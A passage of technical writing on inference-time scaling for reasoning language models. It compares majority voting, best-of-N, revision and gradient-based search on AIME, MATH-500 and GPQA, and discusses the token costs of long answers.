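Recent models already try alternatives and correct themselves within one long answer, so external search is useful only if it improves on that. Voting still helps such models. It raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME by 8.8 points, compared with 26 points for the base Qwen model on MATH-500, but R1-Zero had fewer errors left to remove. Voting eliminated 40% of R1-Zero's errors, 46% of the base Qwen model's, and only 19% of the instruction-tuned Qwen model's. These results come from different benchmarks and numbers of votes, but they don't suggest that training to reason makes voting useless.

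There seems to be less room to improve selection. On the 2025 AIME, GPT-OSS-20B's vote over five answers scored less than six percentage points below a perfect selector, a gap of about two of the 30 problems.

More elaborate searches have done less well on these models. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) compared voting with best-of-N, repeated revision and a method that combines the answers of several models, on MATH, AIME and GPQA. Voting did best for both reasoning and non-reasoning models, though the revision methods ran only once because of their cost, so their results are noisy. Among the hidden-state methods, LTPO gained only three AIME problems out of 60 with Qwen-3-14B, too few to distinguish from chance.

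Each candidate also takes far more computation when the generator reasons at length. Komiyama and colleagues released answers from eleven open models, most of them trained to reason, and the average answer length ranged from about 3,300 tokens for Phi-4-reasoning to about 26,500 for Qwen3-4B. For Qwen3-14B it was about 15,000, so a hundred votes on one question would take about 1.5 million tokens. Bahuguna tried to extend the GPQA test to three reasoning models through paid hosting services but couldn't evaluate any of them on a small budget.

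Long answers are a bigger obstacle for first-order search. The average answer from Qwen3-14B is fifteen times as long as the length limit in ∇-Reasoner's MATH-500 tests, and each gradient step would have to store intermediate results for the whole answer in both the generator and the reward model.

The experiments with gradients of the reward or of the generator's log-probabilities used generators with roughly 1 to 14 billion weights. Their mathematics benchmarks were mainly GSM8K, MATH-500 and the AIME, and leading models now solve nearly all of these problems. ∇-Reasoner's best score on the 2025 AIME was 20.0%, compared with 85.4% for a vote among five answers from GPT-OSS-20B. On problems like these, switching to a better generator improves accuracy far more than any search in these experiments did.

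Search could still help the strongest generators on problems they rarely solve. On these problems, the power law predicts slow but continuing gains from more attempts, provided an exact checker, such as a test suite or a proof assistant, can recognise a success. First-order search would need a reward model with a useful gradient on such problems. The gradient experiments used small generators and mostly easier questions, so they didn't test whether a reward model can provide one.
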